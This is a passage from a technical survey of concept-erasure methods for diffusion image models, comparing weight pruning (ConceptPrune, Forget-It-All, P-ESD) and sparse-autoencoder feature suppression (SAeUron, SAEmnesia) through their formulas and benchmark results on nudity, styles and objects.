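The nudity results vary more. When Deng and colleagues tested ConceptPrune on I2P, the number of exposed body parts detected fell from 743 to 148 (80%) with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 718 to 94 (87%) with version 1.5. These figures count every detection, including feet and armpits, whereas the original paper counts pictures. *Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result, using only the I2P prompts most likely to produce nudity and counting only explicit body parts. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model pruned with ConceptPrune still produced them for 23.9% of the prompts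 before any attack, the highest rate among the six erasure methods compared. ESD's rate was 0.7%. The original paper used version 1.5, and a developer might do better on version 1.4 by choosing a new $k$. Still, the 94% reduction reported in 2024 looks like the favourable end of the range.

### Erasing several concepts at once

To erase several objects, ConceptPrune takes the union of their masks. Chavhan and colleagues found that this left 7% of the erased objects recognisable, compared with 4% for UCE, and warned that erasing a very large number of objects might degrade the pictures overall. Deng and colleagues found damage after erasing only five Imagenette classes together. Accuracy on those five fell to 2.7%, but accuracy on the other five also fell, to 52.4%. Among the classes that weren't erased, only 22.5% of gas pumps were still recognisable.

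Forget-It-All, their own method, keeps the basic design and tightens it in several places. Its score for a weight includes a third factor, the similarity between the neuron's activations and the output that the weight feeds, so a neuron that is very active but contributes little to that output scores lower. The comparison with the reference now has a margin:

$$\max(0,\ \mu_c - \mu_b - \sigma_b)$$

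where $\mu_c$ is the weight's average score with the concept in the prompt, and $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b$ are the average and standard deviation without it. A weight with an average of 0.6 with the concept and 0.5 without it, and a standard deviation of 0.2, gets a zero. ConceptPrune's comparison would have let it through. Forget-It-All also considers how persistently a weight responds across the denoising steps, so a brief spike counts for less, and it requires a weight to rank high both in its row and in the whole layer.

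Forget-It-All's most interesting change is to keep weights that many of the masks share, which a plain union of the masks would zero. It keeps a weight if at least 60% of the erased objects depend on it (80% for styles), on the theory that such a weight helps generate images of all kinds. In the experiment with all ten Imagenette classes, this rule spared only 1,348 of the 207,571 weights that the masks had selected. The CLIP score on COCO captions still rose from 28.3 to 29.5, while accuracy on the erased classes rose only from 1.6% to 1.9%. If so few weights matter that much, polysemantic neurons are a real problem for pruning, but the problem may be largely confined to them.

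With five classes erased, accuracy on the other five was 76.7%, compared with 52.4% for ConceptPrune, and accuracy on the erased classes fell to 2.1%. The rule counts only the concepts listed for erasure, so it does not protect a weight that one erased object shares with a hundred objects that should stay. Deng and colleagues expect quality to decline as the list grows into the hundreds.

Their paper also tests an assumption that ConceptPrune makes without much proof, namely that the second feed-forward matrix is the right place to cut. They applied their method to other matrices in the network instead:

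| Matrix pruned | Accuracy on ten erased classes | Body parts detected on I2P |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 743 |
| Feed-forward, second | 1.9% | 32 |
| Feed-forward, first | 7.0% | 56 |
| Cross-attention, keys | 38.9% | 126 |
| Cross-attention, values | 73.4% | 240 |
| Self-attention, keys | 78.4% | 205 |
| Self-attention, values | 80.8% | 190 |

The feed-forward matrices are bigger than the attention matrices, so zeroing the same percentage of each removes more feed-forward weights. This may explain part of the gap between 81% and 2%, but size alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. For a U-Net, this result is the best evidence so far that much of what a concept depends on passes through the feed-forward layers, downstream of the text input.

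### Learning the mask

Methods like Wanda score each weight separately and don't test whether zeroing the selected weights removes the concept. *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* (Yang, Cao and Xu, 2024) instead uses an erasure loss to select the weights.

They began by looking for neurons, and their way of finding them differs from ConceptPrune's. A neuron in their paper is a whole channel of a convolutional block, which is a map of values over the image grid. They compared the original model with a copy that ESD had already edited, and measured how far the activation of each channel dropped when a prompt named the concept:

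$$\rho = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert z^{*} \rVert_1 - \lVert \tilde z \rVert_1\right]$$

Here $z^{*}$ is the channel's map in the original model, $\tilde z$ is the same map in the edited one, and the norm is the sum of absolute values. In each layer, the five channels with the largest drop are the concept neurons. According to the paper, adversarial prompts can reactivate these neurons in fine-tuned models.

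Yang and colleagues zero individual weights rather than these whole channels, so that they can remove one of a neuron's connections and keep the others. The channels can be polysemantic, and earlier work had found units that represent general properties such as colour or material. When Yang and colleagues zeroed the strongest concept neuron in each layer after erasing nudity with ESD, erasure improved, but FID on COCO captions rose from 14.3 to 17.3.

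Their method multiplies every weight $\theta^{*}$ of the original model by an entry of a mask $M$ and looks for the mask that minimises an erasure loss:

$$\min_M \ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta^{*} \odot M}(x_t, c, t) - y \rVert^2$$

The target $y$ can come from two existing methods. P-ESD uses ESD's target, a prediction steered away from the concept. P-AC uses the target from Ablating Concepts, a fine-tuning method that steers a concept towards a more general one. For the prompt "a cute little Grumpy Cat", P-AC's target is the prediction for "a cute little cat".

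A mask of zeros and ones has no gradient, so training uses a soft version. Each weight gets a trainable number $m$, and its mask entry is

$$M = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10m}}$$

All the $m$ start at 1, where the mask is 0.99995 and the model is practically unchanged. Gradient descent then adjusts the $m$ but not the weights. After training, mask entries above 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0. The mask equals 0.5 at $m = 0$, so a weight is zeroed if training has pushed its $m$ to zero or below. For example, a weight with $m = 0.1$ has a mask value of 0.73 and returns to full strength, while one with $m = -0.1$ has a value of 0.27 and is removed. This rounding makes the final model slightly different from the one that training optimised, though the results suggest this does little harm.

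To erase nudity, P-ESD removed 0.0012% of the weights, about a hundredth of the share ConceptPrune removed. A trained mask can remove so few weights because the loss measures their combined effect, whereas ConceptPrune removes every weight that passes its two tests, whether or not removing it is necessary to erase the concept.

On ordinary prompts, how much pruning improves on fine-tuning with the same loss depends on the concept. For prompts likely to produce nudity, the share of pictures without it rose from 80% with ESD to 95% with P-ESD, and from 63% with Ablating Concepts to 83% with P-AC. On the whole of I2P, the detector found 817 exposed body parts with the unedited model, 122 with ESD and 19 with P-ESD. For Van Gogh's style, the share of pictures without it rose from 84% with ESD to 100% with P-ESD, but P-AC did slightly worse than Ablating Concepts. For four objects that are hard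 to erase with ESD, P-ESD and ESD were within two percentage points of each other, and UCE was about as good.

FID was 13.6 after erasing nudity and 15.1 after erasing style, close to the unedited model's 14.6. This suggests that general image quality held up, but FID was computed across everyday captions, so it would barely change if the model forgot a dog breed or a minor painter. The training loss has no term that protects other concepts, so their protection comes from removing only a small number of weights.

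When P-ESD erases nudity or an object, it prunes only outside the cross-attention layers, and most of the weights it cuts are in the projections and feed-forward layers of the attention blocks. To erase a style, it prunes only cross-attention, mostly the value matrices. Yang and colleagues took this division from ESD, which also erases named artists through cross-attention. P-ESD's style erasure therefore edits the text mapping, as UCE does, but by pruning. Its Van Gogh results provide little evidence about whether the erasure is conditioning-independent and would hold when the style arrives by a route that bypasses those matrices.

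### Masks that change during training

*Roots Beneath the Cut* describes Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Sculpting Memory*, as extending the idea of ConceptPrune with a dynamic mask. The description is misleading, since their mask does not zero any weights. It decides which weights fine-tuning may change:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,(M \odot g)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the erasure loss and $\eta$ the learning rate. Where $M$ is 0, the weight keeps its old value. A warm-up phase picks the weights with the largest accumulated gradients. Every few steps, training then drops some weights from the mask and admits others whose gradients have grown, so the total stays constant. The share that changes places shrinks as training goes on.

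Li and colleagues let the mask change because erasing a second concept alters which weights matter for the first. Fine-tuning to erase a new concept can bring an old one back, and a fixed mask cannot adapt to this. They also steer each concept towards a broader category, so that a request for a tench yields some other fish, and they penalise departures from the version of the model in which the earlier concepts were already erased.

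After they erased all ten Imagenette classes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the classifier recognised 8.4% of the objects. With a fixed mask the figure was 17.5%, so the movement accounts for a good part of the result. ESD-u reached 0%, but after ten rounds of erasure it produced nothing but noisy backgrounds, which is a useful reminder of what a perfect score can mean. On I2P, detections of exposed body parts fell from 743 to 47. (ConceptPrune's 47 on the same prompts is a number of pictures, so the match is a coincidence.)

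The main result, 8.4% accuracy on the erased classes, comes from a mask over half of the cross-attention weights. When the mask covered the whole U-Net, accuracy dropped to 0.1%, but the CLIP score fell from 26.4 to 19.9, which suggests that the images matched little of the prompt. *Sculpting Memory* therefore offers a better way to edit the text mapping for many concepts, but it does not show whether a moving mask could work deeper in the network without badly damaging it.

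### Pruning in diffusion transformers

FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 process text and image in a single attention operation instead of using separate cross-attention layers, so methods that rewrite cross-attention matrices do not fit them. Both still have feed-forward layers, so pruning those layers should in principle work on them too. In November 2026, *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still listed ConceptPrune as a method for first-generation Stable Diffusion only, based on the original paper and its official code.

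Tae and colleagues wrote their own version of ConceptPrune for FLUX.1-dev, covering its 76 feed-forward layers. On the I2P prompts most likely to produce nudity, the pruned model produced it for 9.5% before any attack. The rate for Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 23.9%, but the two models may not have been equally prone to nudity before pruning. The result shows that ConceptPrune has some effect on a transformer, though ESD did better on FLUX too, at 3.5%.

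A learned mask has had a more thorough trial. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, took the idea of masking from Yang and colleagues and applied it to FLUX.1-schnell, a model with 12 billion weights. To keep the number of trainable values manageable, they mask whole neurons, which is the very thing that Yang and colleagues had avoided. They compensate with a different loss. Where P-ESD compares predictions at single denoising steps, their loss compares finished results:

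$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert F_M(x, c) - F(x, \varnothing) \rVert^2 + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert F_M(x, n) - F(x, n) \rVert^2$$

$F$ is the original model's whole generation process from starting noise $x$, and $F_M$ is the same process with the mask. The left-hand term pulls the result for the unwanted concept $c$ towards what the original model generates with no prompt. The right-hand term keeps the results for harmless prompts $n$ as they were, which P-ESD's loss doesn't do, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. Training has to pass gradients back through every generation step, but FLUX.1-schnell needs only a few steps, and the program saves memory by recomputing intermediate values as needed.

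On ordinary prompts, nudity fell from 64% of pictures to 4%, compared with 22% for ESD. Cartoon and film characters such as Batman fell from 100% to 10%. Guns, knives and drugs fell only to 43%, which the paper attributes to their small size in the picture. FID changed little, from 40.4 to between 41 and 45. Twenty prompts were enough for training. When the developers kept only prompts whose pictures had a consistent background, nudity fell to 4%; without this filter, it fell only to 28%. ConceptPrune uses shared seeds for the same reason. If the background changes along with the concept, the method removes neurons for the background.

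The most surprising result is that masking only feed-forward neurons worked poorly in FLUX, leaving nudity in 58% of the pictures and raising FID to 65. Masking only the normalisation layers, which rescale activations between the other layers, left nudity in 28%, and masking both left it in 4%. In Deng and colleagues' experiments on U-Nets, the second feed-forward matrix was by far the best place to cut and worked without cutting elsewhere. The two studies differ in almost everything, including the model, the loss and whether they target whole neurons or single weights, so it is unclear why their results differ. The feed-forward layers may not be the right target for ConceptPrune in a transformer.

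Li and colleagues go further and retrain layers instead of zeroing weights. They find whole linear layers that respond differently to a prompt for the concept than to an empty prompt, then retrain those layers to respond to both in a similar way, using the empty-prompt response as the target. They argue that earlier methods focus on finding the right components but then edit them crudely. This criticism seems fair given the dog breed and gas pump examples.

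### Text chooses the cut

A zeroed weight in a feed-forward layer is zero for every input, so it affects both predictions that guidance combines at each step, including the one the network makes without a prompt.

But these methods use text prompts to choose which weights to remove. ConceptPrune records activations while the model generates images from random noise and a prompt naming the concept, and takes its masks from the first ten steps. P-ESD and the mask for FLUX are also learned from prompts that name the concept. If generation starts from an inverted latent that already contains the outline of a parachute, the model may rely less on the weights that turn the word into a shape and more on weights outside the masks.

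*Forget-It-All* provides some evidence that the selection barely depends on how many samples, and hence how many phrasings, the developer uses, since accuracy on the erased classes was 2.7% with one sample per concept and 1.9% with ten. However, all of those samples were images generated from text prompts. The survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025) notes that pruning methods rely on strong assumptions about how localised a concept is. Handling other kinds of input requires an even stronger assumption, that the concept sits in the same few weights whatever the input. One direct check would be to repeat the selection with image prompts or inverted latents and see how much the masks overlap.

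## Finding a concept's features with a sparse autoencoder and suppressing them

Pruning acts on a network's existing neurons, many of which are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a new set of directions in the network's activations, called features. When training goes well, a feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a dog's ears or the brick pattern of one artistic style. A developer can then suppress that feature without changing the rest of the activation. SAeUron does this at every step as Stable Diffusion generates an image.

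### From activations to features

The SAE takes one activation vector $x$ from one position of the image grid. Its encoder computes a strength for every feature, an operation called TopK keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the others to zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from what remains:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

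The vector $z$ holds the strengths, and $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned offset that centres the data. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d_i$ of one feature, so the decoder adds up the active directions, each multiplied by its strength. In SAeUron, $x$ has 1,280 entries and $z$ has 20,480, with $k$ set to 32. Training keeps every direction at length one, so a strength of 3 means 3 units along that direction.

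The larger dictionary is meant to relieve the crowding that makes neurons polysemantic.

Nobody tells the SAE what a cat is. Training only minimises the error of the rebuilt activation, plus a small extra term:

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

The hope is that the directions that best rebuild many activations from few features will match the things that make up pictures. This is an assumption about the data, and the loss does not enforce it.

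The extra term deals with dead features. A feature that is never in the top $k$ has no effect on the error, so training never improves it and it wastes space. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, la Tour and colleagues, 2024) computes the leftover error $e = x - \hat x$, uses the strongest dead features to produce an estimate $\hat e$ of it, and adds $\lVert e - \hat e \rVert^2$ to the loss. SAeUron adopts this with $\alpha = 1/32$ and counts a feature as dead if it has been inactive for 10 million training vectors. Its SAE for objects still had some dead features after training, while the one for styles had none.

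Plain TopK gives every vector the same number of features, whether its position shows empty sky or a cat's face. SAeUron therefore trains with BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. BatchTopK pools the strengths of all $n$ vectors in a training batch and keeps the $n \times k$ largest. Suppose $k$ is 2 and a batch has two vectors, with strengths (5, 4, 3, 0.5) and (1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1). TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first and 1 and 0.6 from the second. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 1, so the first vector gets three features and the second gets one.

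SAeUron's pictures average 8,192 active features, or 32 for each of the 256 grid positions, but individual pictures range from 5,103 to 11,276. The drawback of BatchTopK is that a vector's features depend on the rest of the batch. After training, Bussmann and colleagues avoid this with a fixed threshold, while Cywiński and Deja return to a fixed $k$.

### Where SAeUron places its autoencoders

For UnlearnCanvas, Cywiński and Deja trained one SAE for styles and one for objects, each on the output of a single U-Net block. Each block is a transformer layer that includes self-attention and feed-forward parts, though they call it a cross-attention block. Other researchers put SAEs on the text encoder instead, which erases the text mapping.

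SAeUron chose the blocks by bypassing each one in turn and checking which visual attribute degraded most. Bypassing the style block removed the style almost completely. Objects remained visible whichever block was bypassed, so SAeUron used the block whose absence degraded them most. This suggests that the model generates objects with several blocks, and that editing only one of them erases an object incompletely. Consistent with this, SAeUron is much better at erasing styles than objects.

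The training data come from 80 short prompts for each of the 20 objects. Adding "in {style} style" brings the total to 81,600 prompts, or 51 versions of each, which is consistent with fifty styles plus the plain wording. Each generation takes 50 steps, and at each step the block outputs one vector per grid position, for a total of about a billion vectors per block. On a single graphics card, training took 28 hours for the object SAE and 59 hours for the style SAE.

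Guidance needs two runs at each step, and Cywiński and Deja collected training vectors only from the one with the prompt. When they erase a concept, however, the SAE processes both. According to the documentation of Eval-Learn, a library for testing erasure methods, its version of SAeUron edits only the prompted run. For any concept other than nudity, it also picks the features with the highest average strength on 20 pictures of the concept, without comparing them to anything else. Results from that version are therefore weak evidence about the published method.

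### Scoring the features

SAeUron needs to know which of the 20,480 features belong to the target concept $c$. It runs the model on a validation set of prompts $D$, which divides into prompts with the concept, $D_c$, and prompts without it, $D_{\neg c}$. Each feature $i$ gets a score at each denoising step $t$:

$$\text{score}(i,t,c) = s_{i,t}(D_c) - s_{i,t}(D_{\neg c}), \qquad s_{i,t}(S) = \frac{\mu(i,t,S)}{\delta + \sum_j \mu(j,t,S)}$$

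Here $\mu$ is the average strength of a feature over a set, and $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For any set of prompts $S$, $s_{i,t}(S)$ is the feature's share of all feature activity, so the score is its share when the concept is present minus its share when the concept is absent.

The score uses each feature's share of the total strength because some concepts make the whole dictionary more active. If the average strengths add up to 100 for pictures of cats and 80 for other pictures, a whisker feature that averages 4 with cats and 0.8 without has shares of 0.04 and 0.01, so its score is 0.03. A soft-shading feature that averages 8 and 7.2 has shares of 0.08 and 0.09, so its score is −0.01, although the raw difference of 0.8 would make it look slightly related to cats.

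Nearly all scores are close to zero. SAeUron discards dead features and the 1% that are active most often, then selects the $\tau_c$ features with the highest scores. Because it edits activations, it can select different features at different steps, such as one while the outline forms and another while fur appears. ConceptPrune has to combine its early steps into one permanent mask.

The two methods also differ in what they compare the concept with. ConceptPrune's reference prompts leave the object out, whereas SAeUron contrasts cats with nineteen other objects, among them dogs, bears and rabbits. A feature for fur scores lower because it also responds to these animals. But most of the nineteen objects have no fur, so a feature for furry heads in general can still score highest.

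### The suppression rule

During generation, SAeUron inserts the SAE between the chosen block and the next one. At every grid position it computes the feature strengths $f_i(x)$ and changes those of the selected features $F_c$:

$$f_i(x) \leftarrow \begin{cases} \gamma_c\,\mu(i,t,D_c)\,f_i(x) & \text{if } i \in F_c \text{ and } f_i(x) > \mu(i,t,D) \\ f_i(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The multiplier $\gamma_c$ is negative. The threshold $\mu(i,t,D)$ is the feature's average strength over the validation set, and it prevents edits at positions where the feature is weakly active.

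For example, a selected feature might have strength 3 at one position. Its average strength is 0.5 over the whole validation set and 2 on the concept's own pictures, and the multiplier is −1. Since 3 is above 0.5, the rule changes the strength to −1 × 2 × 3 = −6. This moves the activation 9 units along the feature's direction, whereas setting the feature to zero would move it 3 units. At a neighbouring position where the strength is 0.4, nothing changes.

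Cywiński and Deja describe the multiplier as "normalized" by the feature's average activation on the concept, but their formula and pseudocode both multiply by that average. A feature that responds strongly to the concept is therefore suppressed more than its activation strength alone would account for.

For styles, one feature and a multiplier of −1 were enough in every case. For objects, Cywiński and Deja tuned the settings separately for each one and used 1 to 30 features with multipliers from −5 to −30. With a multiplier of −20, the feature in the example would go from 3 to −120. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) shows that edits of this size often leave visible damage in the picture.

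### Why zeroing is not enough

Cywiński and Deja tried different settings on cats, dogs and towers. Setting features to zero gave an unlearning accuracy (UA) of at most 8.7%, even with 30 features. If the model built a cat from these features, zeroing them should have removed it. With a multiplier of −5, the same 30 features gave a UA of 91.7%. A single feature reached 63.3% with a multiplier of −25.

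Suppressing the features more strongly doesn't always improve unlearning accuracy (UA). With 30 features, UA was 97.0% at a multiplier of −20 but 78.7% at −30. Cywiński and Deja conclude that a broad range of settings gives similar results. This is true of retain accuracy, which stayed above 91% throughout, but UA varied more than their conclusion suggests.

Setting a feature to zero had already proved insufficient in a language model. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, suppressed a feature that responds to text about evolution and natural selection while a small model answered a biology question. With the feature at zero, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. It settled on a wrong answer only when they forced the feature to about −20.

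A likely explanation is that the selected features hold only part of the concept. The rest is in features that SAeUron didn't select, in parts of the activation that the SAE fails to capture, and in other blocks of the network. A large negative value can outweigh these remaining parts but doesn't remove them, so a prompt that evokes the concept more strongly, or through other features, could make the model generate it again.

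Another possible explanation is that the encoder acts only as a detector, and any large push, in whatever direction, may disrupt the generation of what it detects. Farrell and colleagues tested this by keeping the detection but pushing along the directions of random features. In one model the erasure became much weaker, so the direction mattered there. In a slightly older model, random directions worked just as well. A similar control for SAeUron would help show whether its features are specific to what they remove.

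### What the autoencoder misses

The SAE for objects leaves 18% of the variance unexplained when it reconstructs activations, and the SAE for styles leaves 20%. If SAeUron passed the reconstructed activation to the next block, every picture would lose that information, including those unrelated to the erased concept.

It therefore adds the reconstruction error back after the edit. Writing $z'$ for the edited strengths, the next block receives

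$$x' = W_{\text{dec}}\,z' + b_{\text{pre}} + (x - \hat x) = x + \sum_{i \in F_c} (z'_i - z_i)\,d_i$$

On the right-hand side, the SAE's approximation cancels out, so the only change to the activation is a shift along the selected features. In the example above, $x' = x - 9d_i$. Where no selected feature exceeds its threshold, the activation is unchanged, which is probably a large part of why SAeUron does so little harm to unrelated concepts. However, any trace of the target concept in the fifth that the SAE leaves unexplained also remains.

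(The pseudocode writes the error as a difference between two vectors of feature strengths. Such a vector has 20,480 entries and can't be added to an activation with 1,280, so this looks like a slip in the notation.)

Cassano and colleagues write SAeUron's rule without the error term, so the reconstructed activation replaces the original everywhere. Implementing it that way would make the method noticeably more destructive.

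### Results on UnlearnCanvas

SAeUron's figures in the version published at the ICML conference in 2025 are averages over five random seeds. The strongest competitor is SalUn, a fine-tuning method that uses a saliency map to decide which weights to change:

| | SAeUron | SalUn |
|---|---|---|
| Style erased: UA | 95.80% | 86.26% |
| Style erased: IRA | 99.10% | 90.39% |
| Style erased: CRA | 99.40% | 95.08% |
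| Object erased: UA | 78.82% | 86.91% |
| Object erased: IRA | 95.47% | 96.35% |
| Object erased: CRA | 95.58% | 99.59% |
| FID | 62.15 | 61.05 |

SAeUron's results on styles are excellent. ESD removes styles a little more reliably but harms the other styles far more. On objects, SalUn is better than SAeUron on all three measures. ESD and UCE also remove objects more reliably than SAeUron, but they do much more damage.

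SAeUron's averages are 98.10% for styles and 89.96% for objects. The first preprint had 97.85% and 83.69%, so papers that cite it may give different numbers depending on the version they used. For objects, Cassano and colleagues report a UA of 87.16%, an IRA of 85.57% and a CRA of 74.14%. Their results have more erasure and more damage, as expected if the error term were missing, but different multipliers could have the same effect, so the cause is unclear.

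The UA of 78.82% is an average of very unequal results. After erasure, the classifier still recognised the object in this share of pictures:

| Erased object | Still recognised |
|---|---|
| Dogs, frogs, jellyfish, sandwiches | 0% |
| Cats | 0.6% |
| Horses | 10.8% |
| Flowers | 23.8% |
| Towers | 50.0% |
| Butterflies | 53.4% |
| Trees | 67.2% |
| Statues | 73.0% |
| Humans | 91.4% |

The method works almost perfectly on most animals but hardly at all on people, which Cywiński and Deja attribute to humans being a complicated class. This is a serious weakness because someone might want to use the method to block unwanted pictures of people.

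The average retain accuracy also obscures large losses on individual objects. When cats were erased, the classifier recognised no dogs and only 3% of rabbits. When rabbits were erased, it recognised no cats, though dogs were spared. When fish were erased, it recognised only 10.6% of frogs and 4.6% of rabbits, which is harder to explain. IRA can still be 95% because each figure is an average over nineteen other objects, most of which have nothing in common with the erased one.

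The SAE has an advantage over pruning here because researchers can inspect what went wrong. Cywiński and Deja found that cats and dogs share one selected feature during the first ten of 100 denoising steps, and that it responds to the heads of both animals. In the main experiment, SAeUron suppresses one feature per step for cats. If that is the shared feature, the edit targets animal heads in general for the first ten steps, and the dog has already lost its outline by the time a feature specific to cats takes over.

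Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, trace this kind of damage to the training loss, which is lower when related concepts share features because the SAE can then rebuild them with fewer active features. They found the problem to be worst when the target is a combination of concepts, such as dogs in a cartoon style. Erasing that combination with SAeUron also degrades cartoon-style flowers, because the two share the features for cartoons.

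### Nudity and other unwanted content

For nudity, Cywiński and Deja trained a new SAE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 30,000 everyday COCO captions plus the prompts "naked man" and "naked woman" so that the SAE could learn the relevant features. They then selected features that were active for these two prompts and inactive for ordinary captions. On the I2P prompts, detections of exposed body parts fell from 743 to 18, compared with 123 for ESD-u and 182 for UCE. FID on COCO captions rose only from 14.04 to 14.37.

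This is one of the best results on this test, which is a little surprising because the same approach could not erase humans from UnlearnCanvas. Nudity may be easier because bare skin is a texture with a fairly constant look, closer to a style than to an object.

SAeUron did poorly on the other kinds of content in I2P. A classifier flagged 46.9% of the unedited model's pictures as inappropriate, compared with 44.6% of SAeUron's and 31.1% of ESD-x's. For hate, harassment and violence, SAeUron's rates were slightly higher than the unedited model's. Cywiński and Deja explain that their features correspond to visible things such as whiskers or blood, and that harassment has no such parts. This explanation is plausible, and it means that a developer needs to break an abstract concept down into visible things before using this method.

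### Many concepts, and concepts the autoencoder never saw

Once the SAE exists, erasing another concept only requires adding its features to the list. Cywiński and Deja erased six styles one after another and found that SAeUron kept its performance while the fine-tuning methods deteriorated. In a more extreme test, they erased 49 of the 50 styles at once, with a UA of 99.29%. The remaining style was still recognisable in 96.67% of pictures, and objects were recognisable in 95.00%. They repeated this for three random choices and saw almost no degradation.

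Forget-It-All, by comparison, needed special handling for the weights its masks shared when it erased ten objects. But this comparison favors SAeUron, because styles are its best case. Each style needs a single feature with a small multiplier, so the 49 styles together use at most 49 of the 20,480 features at any step. Twenty objects would take up to 305 features, with much larger multipliers and with overlaps like the one between cats and dogs.

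The running costs are small. The SAE slows generation by 1.92% and takes up 0.2 GB of storage.

In a harder test, Cywiński and Deja trained an SAE on 25 of the 50 styles and used it to erase all of them. For the styles it had seen, UA was 99.76% and IRA 99.23%. For the others, UA was 51.00% and IRA 67.38%, so about half of the pictures still showed the style and a third of the pictures in other styles were no longer recognisable. The dictionary probably has no direction for an unfamiliar style, so the method selects features that belong partly to other styles. The results are still some evidence that SAEs generalise, as Cywiński and Deja suggest, because a dictionary with nothing relevant in it would have done worse.

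Before training the SAE, the developer has to know roughly which concepts will need erasing. If an artist complains a year later, the SAE may not have learned features for that artist's style.

### Do the features follow the picture or the prompt?

SAeUron's features come from text-prompted generation, in blocks that have just received the text. A "cat" feature could therefore be responding to the word rather than to anything in the picture. If so, suppressing it would be another way of erasing the mapping from text to image, and the model would still generate a cat when prompted for one without text.

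Heat maps are the simplest evidence that the features don't just detect words. Butterfly features are active on the butterfly, whatever the style and background. The feature for a style called Bricks is active on the brick pattern in the background but not on the object in front of it. Cassano and colleagues also used the features to mark the positions that contain an object, and found that the marked area starts out scattered and tightens around the object as the noise clears. These patterns make a pure word detector unlikely but don't rule it out, because cross-attention also carries information about a word mainly to the positions where its object is forming.

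Cywiński and Deja therefore tested the features without giving the network the text, recording feature strengths only from guidance's unconditioned run, which uses an empty prompt. They kept two features for each of the 20 objects. They then gave each picture the most common label among the five other pictures with the most similar strengths on these features. Accuracy was high at most steps, compared with 5% for random guessing. A similar test with one feature per style also worked, though accuracy rose later in the process.

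In the unconditioned run, no word for "cat" reaches the cross-attention layers. At a given step, only the latent differs between a cat picture and a tower picture, so the features must be responding to something in the latent. The SAE was also not trained on activations from unconditioned runs. This is good evidence that the features respond to visual content even without text.

But guidance had pushed the latent towards a cat at every earlier step, so whatever the features detect came from the prompt. The test separates the features from the text only at the moment of measurement. The model generated every cat in the test from a prompt containing the word. Other features might respond to latents inverted from photographs or to pictures made from image prompts, and the test includes neither.

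It also measures only whether the features reveal which object is present. The generator may not need those features to produce the object, and the poor results of zeroing suggest that it doesn't, since the object still appears after they are removed.

When Cywiński and Deja used randomly chosen features instead of the selected ones, accuracy was lower but still far above chance. They read this as a sign that the SAE learns meaningful visual attributes throughout. But it also means that information about the object is spread widely over the dictionary, which is a drawback for erasure. After SAeUron suppresses its handful of features, the rest of the network could still get that information from the others.

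Another experiment gives more direct evidence that a feature can cause a style to appear. Cywiński and Deja generated pictures from an empty prompt and, at each step, added the direction of a style's feature to the activations. The pictures took on the style, as examples for Picasso, pastel and three others show. At least for styles, which are also where suppression works best, the feature can therefore produce the concept rather than only indicate its presence. But the experiment adds a feature, while erasure suppresses one, so it doesn't show whether the model can also produce the style without that feature. Testing this would require suppressing the feature while inducing the style in some other way.

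## Reducing the damage: one feature per concept and patch replacement

SAeUron has two faults. First, its autoencoder trains without labels, so a concept such as flowers usually ends up spread over several features, which is called feature splitting, and the developer has to search for the right group. Second, its large negative multipliers can push activations far outside the range that the network produced in training. Later layers never learned to handle such values, so the picture may contain a grey blob where the object would have been.

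### Binding a concept to one feature

SAEmnesia tackles feature splitting by adding labels. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, take the labels from the prompts: every activation vector that they record while the model draws a cat in a cartoon style counts as an example of both "cat" and "cartoon". They start from an SAE trained in the ordinary way and use SAeUron's score to pick the best-matching feature for each of the 20 objects and 50 styles in UnlearnCanvas. Further training then ties each concept more closely to its feature, with this loss:

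$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \beta\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{CA}} + \eta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DC}}) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{1}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}$ is the usual reconstruction loss. The concept assignment term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CA}}$, does most of the new work. For a vector labelled with a set of concepts $T$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CA}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{c \in T} -\log \sigma(v_{i_c})$$

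where $v_{i_c}$ is the raw strength of the feature assigned to concept $c$, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the cat feature has a raw strength of −2 on a vector labelled "cat", the penalty is 2.13. At 0 it is 0.69 and at 3 only 0.05, so training raises the strength until the feature responds reliably to cats.

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DC}}$ is the average correlation between object features and style features. Training lowers it so that the cat feature doesn't also represent cartoon style. $\mathcal{L}_{1}$ penalises the total strength of all features, which keeps most of them inactive. Cassano and colleagues set $\beta$ to 3; at 10, the model produced completely white images.

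The labels describe the whole picture, but the SAE processes one grid position at a time, so a patch of sky behind a cat also counts as "cat". The concept assignment term also ignores concepts that are absent, so it doesn't stop the cat feature from responding to dogs. Even so, training does concentrate the concepts. For flowers, the highest score of any feature rose from 0.0166 to 0.0404. At most denoising steps, a simple classifier that used only the top feature for each object was nearly as accurate as one that used all the features. The test didn't try the other features without the assigned ones, so they may still contain the information.

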